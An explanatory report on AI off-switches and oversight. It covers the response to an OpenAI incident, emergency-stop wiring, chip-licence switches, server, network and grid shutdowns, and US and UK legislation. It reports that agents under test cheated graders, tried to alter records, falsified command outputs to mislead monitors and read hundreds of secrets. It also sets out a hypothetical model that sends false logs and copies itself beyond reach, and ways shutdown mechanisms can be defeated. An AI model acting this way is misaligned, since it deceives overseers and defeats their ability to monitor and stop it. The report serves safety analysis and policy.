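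OpenAI has since changed its rules so that the decision in effect fails closed, and responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false positive. The company also aims to send notifications within 30 minutes, so a pause should come within about an hour. If these rules had covered the alert on 19 July, responders would have paused the tests by about 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI eventually aims to automate shutdown for severe problems.

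The stop also took a long time to carry out. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, but it didn't report until 23 July that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down. It then found another version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests by workload, type of agent or task.

### Intact logs with false contents

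Agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader. OpenAI observed attempts to erase or alter records, but none affected the logs its monitors and graders read. Wijk and colleagues likewise found no successful attempt to edit past entries in the transcripts up to 13 July. They couldn't rule out later changes, because agents gained access to more of OpenAI's systems after that date.

An unaltered log can still mislead a monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the output of their own commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The log accurately recorded the text that came back, but the listed command hadn't produced that text. In one transcript, a command that should have paused returned at once with unrelated text. Protecting the log can't prevent this form of desync. To detect it, a monitor needs a separate record of what the machine did.

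The falsified outputs the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed how agents had set them up. More sophisticated cases would have been harder to find. The investigators searched with classifiers built on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the classifiers missed several already known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigators think the classifiers missed cases mainly because the falsification was complex and happened in background processes. Gaps in the transcripts may have contributed. A different model might have missed the same cases.

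### What outsiders could establish about Anthropic's monitoring

An outside reviewer can have separate staff and interests and still share the company's inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. It distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity separately, from blocking measures such as sandboxes and classifiers. The asynchronous monitoring also covers training and evaluations, the kind of activity OpenAI's monitors didn't cover. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment risk assessment.

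METR reviewed that assessment in October, working only from the internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

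The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the reviewers were still relying on Anthropic's description of the monitoring, and they would have had little chance of finding a blind spot that the description left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

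METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review didn't assess monitoring. To do that with comparable independence, reviewers would need raw records of what the agents did and which actions the monitors flagged. Wijk and colleagues found the falsified outputs at OpenAI only because they could read the transcripts themselves.

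## Whether a hardware off switch survives the failure it must stop

In the Facebook and AWS outages, people lost control of machines because their tools relied on the systems that had failed. A hardware off switch should be less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on the AI system's software. But it acts on the equipment that keeps the system running, so the switch and the system always share some part. How much this matters depends on what happens when that part fails.

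### The wiring of an emergency stop

Factory engineers settled on an answer to this problem long ago. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, describes three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- **Category 1** uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, and then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

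An emergency stop has to be category 0, which cuts the power at once, or category 1, which uses power to stop the machine and then cuts it. Cutting the power at once isn't always safest, because a heavy blade may stop sooner if its motor brakes it than if it coasts.

The red button on the machine is part of a closed loop of wire. While the machine runs, current in the loop holds shut the switch that supplies power to the motor. Pressing the button breaks the loop, so the switch springs open and the motor loses power. A cut wire or a loose terminal also stops the motor, so in the terms used for AI monitors, the stop fails closed, even though the electrical switch opens.

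The loop can share a power supply with the machine, because losing that supply stops the machine anyway. A shared part does no harm if its failure leaves the system stopped.

Some faults still prevent a stop. Current can bypass the button if two wires of the loop are crushed together, and the switch's contacts can weld shut. More dangerous machines therefore have two loops and two switches, with a relay that compares them. If one switch welds shut, the other cuts the power, and the relay prevents a restart until someone repairs the fault. Releasing the button must not by itself restart the machine.

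Switching off the power to an AI system's server is a category 0 stop. Letting a coding agent finish moving a database before shutting down the server is closer to category 1. The second approach relies on the agent behaving properly until the move is finished, so it suits a confused agent better than a hostile one.

### Five places to stop an AI system

Operators and governments could stop an AI system at five levels, and the choice affects who has to act and how much else stops with it.

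| Level | Who acts | Shared with the AI system | Speed and precision | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Whoever issues the chip's licences | The chip, its power and its clock | Hours or days, depending on the licence; can single out one chip | Tampering, a stolen signing key |
| Server | The server's operator | Circuit board, power supply, often a network | Seconds; stops everything on one machine | Stolen passwords, automatic restart elsewhere |
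| Network | Cloud providers, carriers, internet exchanges | Cables, routers, sometimes the operator's own access | Seconds for one address, much longer for every route | A single missed route |
| Facility | The data centre's operator | The building's power system and staff | Minutes once staff agree; stops a room or a building | An operator who is unwilling, unreachable or deceived |
| Grid | A utility, perhaps under a court order | The outside power supply | Slow without clear legal authority; stops a whole site or more | Batteries and generators |

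A narrow stop is usually better if it works. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that blocking an address or an account may be enough against a person misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped its sandbox unnoticed may require several broad stops at once. Whoever orders a stop first needs to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to verify that it worked, and a hardware switch provides none of this information.

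### A licence inside the chip

A chip-level switch sounds like a remote control for turning a chip off. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes something closer to a parking meter. The chip stops unless somebody keeps giving it permission to continue:

1. A small circuit in the chip, called a security block, generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends this number to a licensing authority.
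3. If the authority agrees that the chip may keep running, it signs a licence containing the number with its private key.
4. The security block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has put in the chip. It also checks that the licence contains the number it generated, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds to the chip's usage allowance, which runs down as the chip works.
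6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block cuts off signals that the chip needs for its calculations until a new licence arrives.

Petrie proposes putting thousands of these blocks in each AI chip, so an attacker with the chip in a laboratory would have to disable many of them rather than one.

The switch and the AI system share the chip, but the switch has its own logic. Software running on the chip can't rewrite the switch's circuit, and it can't use the circuit to create a licence because the private key is never on the chip. Sharing power is harmless because a chip without power can't run. Sharing a clock is also safer here than for a watchdog timer. If the clock freezes, the allowance stops running down, but the chip also stops calculating. An attacker who could slow the counter without slowing the rest of the chip would be dangerous, so both should run on the same clock.

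But thousands of identical blocks share any design mistake. An error in their signature check would let the same forged licence through every block on every chip, much as both of Ariane 5's inertial units failed on the same number. Petrie describes several variants of the block that manufacturers could mix, which should reduce this risk.

A switch that relies on licences expiring is slow. Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and the chip renews it only when it runs out. If the authority decides at a random moment to stop renewing, the chip has 12 hours left on average, and a coding agent that runs a command every 5 seconds could run 8,640 more commands in that time. So the switch could end a long campaign but couldn't prevent a particular deletion.

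Shorter licences would stop the chip sooner but, like a strict heartbeat limit, would cause more false stops. A three-hour outage at the licensing authority would stop about an eighth of the chips with 24-hour licences and all those with one-hour licences. Owners could renew early to avoid this, but their chips would then run longer after the authority decided to stop them.

Manufacturers can't add a new circuit to chips they have already sold. In an earlier paper, Petrie proposed issuing licences through a chip's firmware (its built-in software) and thought Nvidia's H100 might already have the required features. Firmware licensing could work on some existing chips, though an attacker with physical access could defeat it more easily than a new circuit.

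### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, rejected hardware kill switches in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure. He said hackers and hostile governments would try to take control of it, and customers could neither remove it nor turn it off. Reber compared it with the Clipper chip, a US government scheme of the 1990s that gave officials a way into encrypted calls and turned out to have security flaws.

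Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Chinese officials had just questioned the company about alleged backdoors in its chips, and American politicians were proposing to track where the chips went.

Supporters of such switches reply that they aren't asking for a secret backdoor. A manufacturer could publish the circuit for outsiders to inspect, and buyers would know about it. Petrie's design also has no "off" command for a hacker to send. To turn chips off, an attacker would have to keep valid licences from reaching them until their allowances ran out. Someone who stole the signing key could cause a missed stop by issuing licences that kept chips running against the authority's wishes.

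This answers the worry about a hacker instantly disabling the world's chips, but Nvidia is right that the key is a single point of failure. If a million chips rely on one key and somebody steals it, the off switch stops working on all of them at once. If the authority loses the key, all the chips eventually stop. In reliability engineering terms, the beta factor for a stolen key is 1, however many security blocks each chip has.

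The authority could split its power between several keys. Suppose there are three, and in a given year each has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost, independently of the others:

| Signatures a licence needs | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that the authority can't |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
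| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two of the three keys cuts both risks by a factor of more than 30. But if all three keyholders use the same make of device to store their keys, and thieves have a 0.5% chance of finding a way into it, the chance of theft rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%, which removes most of the benefit. The authority could also give different batches of chips different keys, so that one theft would affect only one batch.

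On balance, Nvidia's objection is a good reason not to let one organisation hold one key for every chip. It is a weaker argument against expiring licences in general, though whoever ran such a scheme would have to protect it for as long as the chips were in use.

### Servers and networks

Operators can already switch off most servers remotely. A typical server contains a baseboard management controller, a small second computer that can turn the main one off even after a crash. The controller has its own processor and software, and it stays on when the rest of the server is off.

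The management controller that serves as a server's off switch is on the same circuit board as the server, and an intruder who controls the server can sometimes reach it. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them bypass the login in AMI's MegaRAC, controller software used in several companies' servers. A buyer who chose servers from two manufacturers for variety could have had the same flaw in both off switches.

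Where the operator keeps the controller's password matters as much as the controller's design. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI read hundreds of secrets from a company's secret store. If an off switch's password is kept in a similar store, an agent could use it before the operator does.

Switching off the right server may not stop the agent for long. Cloud software usually treats a server that stops responding as broken and restarts its work on another machine, so the agent will start again a few minutes later unless the operator also cancels the job.

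Cutting the network avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require access to the server. But it leaves the agent running and still connected to the machines on its side of the break, and the operators may cut off their own access too, as Facebook did.

Disconnecting a large site completely may involve many companies. Suppose ten carriers and other network operators each control a route, and each has a 95% chance of blocking it in time. If they act independently, the chance that all ten routes close is about 60%, and an agent needs only one open route to stay connected.

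### Cutting the power

Many data centres have an emergency power-off control that lets firefighters make a room safe. It can disconnect the equipment from the batteries as well as the mains, so backup power doesn't keep it running. This is the closest thing in a data centre to a factory's emergency stop button. If the control works without the building's computer network, an AI system can't easily prevent someone from using it. But using it also cuts power to every other customer with equipment in the room.

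Cutting the supply from the grid is much less reliable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The changeover is automatic. In July 2024, for instance, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power.

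Cutting grid power to a data centre starts its backup generators, whereas it would stop a factory machine. Backup power and automatic restarts protect customers from accidental outages, but they respond to a deliberate shutdown in the same way. Using the power supply as an off switch therefore means disabling the backup too, which usually requires the operator's cooperation or people inside the building. Anyone who has either can use the facility's own controls instead of cutting grid power.

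The law adds further delay. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and cutting power through the grid would be a weak backup at best.

### Six steps that can fail together

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder, starting with the least disruptive. For each step they give a reason it might fail:

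1. **Detection and monitoring**, by the developer or the company using the model. The system may hide what it is doing, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
2. **Voluntary disconnection from the network, or cancelling passwords and accounts**, by the developer or cloud provider. The system may have accounts that nobody knows about.
3. **Shutting down the model**, by the developer. Copies may be running on machines the developer doesn't control.
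4. **Shutting down the facility**, by the data centre's operator. The operator may refuse, be unreachable or have been compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. **Compelled disconnection from the network**, by carriers, exchanges and data centre operators. There may be too many routes, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable.
6. **Disconnection from the grid**, by a utility, grid operator or government. Backup power may keep the site running, or the system may have computing power abroad.

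They illustrate this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The model's developer has no control over this copy. Over several weeks, the model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new accounts under the firm's name. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

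The system in this case is only moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that people could identify. This makes the case useful, because in a civilisational emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The case also isn't entirely speculative. Colgan and colleagues note signs that agents under test may be able to evade monitoring, and agents have already used accounts and passwords their operators didn't know about.

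The first of the six steps, detection, prompts people to try the other five, which are ways to stop the system. If each of those five failed independently 10% of the time, all five would fail only once in 100,000 attempts. But if detection also fails 10% of the time, the system keeps running in about 10% of cases, and adding more off switches hardly changes that.

The five stops may not fail independently. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could cause several failures itself by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by compromising the computers that carry the order. They argue that such a system would try to make every step fail. If there is a 1% chance that the system has gained one administrator's account that can block all five stops, the chance that every stop fails rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

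A designer who accepts this argument should look for shutdown steps that don't all rely on the same accounts, messages and people. A technician who can reach the power-off control and confirm an order through a channel the AI system can't access adds more protection than another shutdown command in the same administrator's console. The technician still needs a warning, which should also come from a monitor whose evidence the system can't rewrite.

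### Proposed laws in the United States

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make large AI companies maintain an off switch. The companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. If the department decided that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a company to use these powers, and could fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day.

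The bill doesn't require the off switch to be independent of the AI system, or require a company to test it before an emergency. The department would inspect only after the company reported that it had carried out an order. The bill also excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company might therefore discover during an emergency that its off switch didn't work, repair it three weeks later and avoid a penalty.

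The bill counts it as an incident when an AI system interferes with a lawful shutdown or hides from a monitor or shutdown mechanism. But the department's remedy is an order to the company, which might have to carry it out with the same mechanism the system had just interfered with. The department could perhaps deal with independence and testing in its detailed rules. It would also have to publish standards for shutting down AI systems, but these would be voluntary.

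The bill's scope leaves other gaps. It covers models that would cost more than $100 million to develop at market prices for cloud computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' case would probably earn too little to be covered. The model's developer might be covered, but it couldn't switch off the firm's copy. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and models that companies don't offer to others. OpenAI's July incident began in a test and mostly involved a model the company had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

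At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted to pass it before the current Congress ended in January, when unpassed bills lapse and have to be reintroduced. Senator John Kennedy had also planned a kill-switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a vote.

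California has come closer to requiring tests. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. A draft of its successor, SB 53, would only have required them to disclose whether they had this ability, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom revived the kill-switch idea this September.

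California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told a state agency to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including whether to require a kill switch for the most advanced models. An independent organisation would carry out ongoing checks that the switch worked. Unlike the inspections in the federal bill, these checks could reveal a broken switch before an emergency.

The agency's recommendations followed on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have to show they can shut their models down,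 and that the state could use its power when a company refused to act.

These proposals call for independent inspectors, but neither the order nor the governor's summary calls for the switch to be independent of the AI system. An inspector might well discover that a switch relied on the agent's own network or passwords, but only by testing it while those were unavailable. Nearly any switch would pass if the inspector just watched the company turn off a cooperative model that was working normally.

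Even the inspectors' independence needs some protection. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. The expert group suggested that the state might assign auditors to companies rather than let companies hire their own.

None of this was law in early December. State legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to work with them on shutdown powers. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving independent verification organisations, so regular tests of a switch probably won't start soon. Congress might also restrict what California can do. As introduced, the federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new requirements on audits and incident reports, though one of its sponsors proposed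 in November to let stricter state laws stand.

### The British debate

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported in early September that members of the House of Lords wanted the British government to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The government rejected the idea within days. According to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

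That is a sound reason not to rely on a national switch, but a weaker reason not to have one. If a dangerous agent were running in a British data centre, a power to stop it there would be useful whatever was happening abroad. It would also help if British hospitals and power companies were under attack while foreign users could still reach the model, provided officials could block the attack's route into the country.

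The government has sought other powers instead. In October, it proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and keep them from recurring. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticizes how much discretion the amendment would give ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspectors with these powers could at least find out whether a company's own off switch worked.

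### When copies run elsewhere

An off switch in one machine, building or country can't stop a copy running elsewhere. How serious this is depends on what has been copied. Most AI agents are fairly small programs that send requests to a large model on its developer's servers. An agent may copy its program to a hundred computers, but every copy still needs the model, so the developer can stop all of them by refusing their requests. For these agents, the developer's servers are the best place for an off switch.

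Once other people have the model's weights, the developer has no such control. The developer may have published the weights or licensed them to another company, or a person or an AI system may have stolen them. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the places where a copy might run are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the site where the developer trained it.

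Responders must then stop copies faster than new ones appear. Suppose each running copy sets up another every 6 hours, and responders need 24 hours to find a copy and shut it down. Each copy will make about four more before they stop it, so the total keeps growing even though they eventually stop every copy they find. The total shrinks only if they can usually stop a copy within 6 hours. A faster power switch would hardly help, because they spend most of the 24 hours finding the copy and persuading somebody to act. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and say that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on the others.

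Expiring chip licences are the only kind of hardware switch here that could stop a copy after it had moved to another country, because a chip needs renewals wherever it is. But the licensing authority would have to know which chips were running the copies. If it didn't, it could refuse licences to every chip in a region, but that would also halt work at the hospitals, banks and laboratories that depended on them. The copies could still run on any chip made without the switch.
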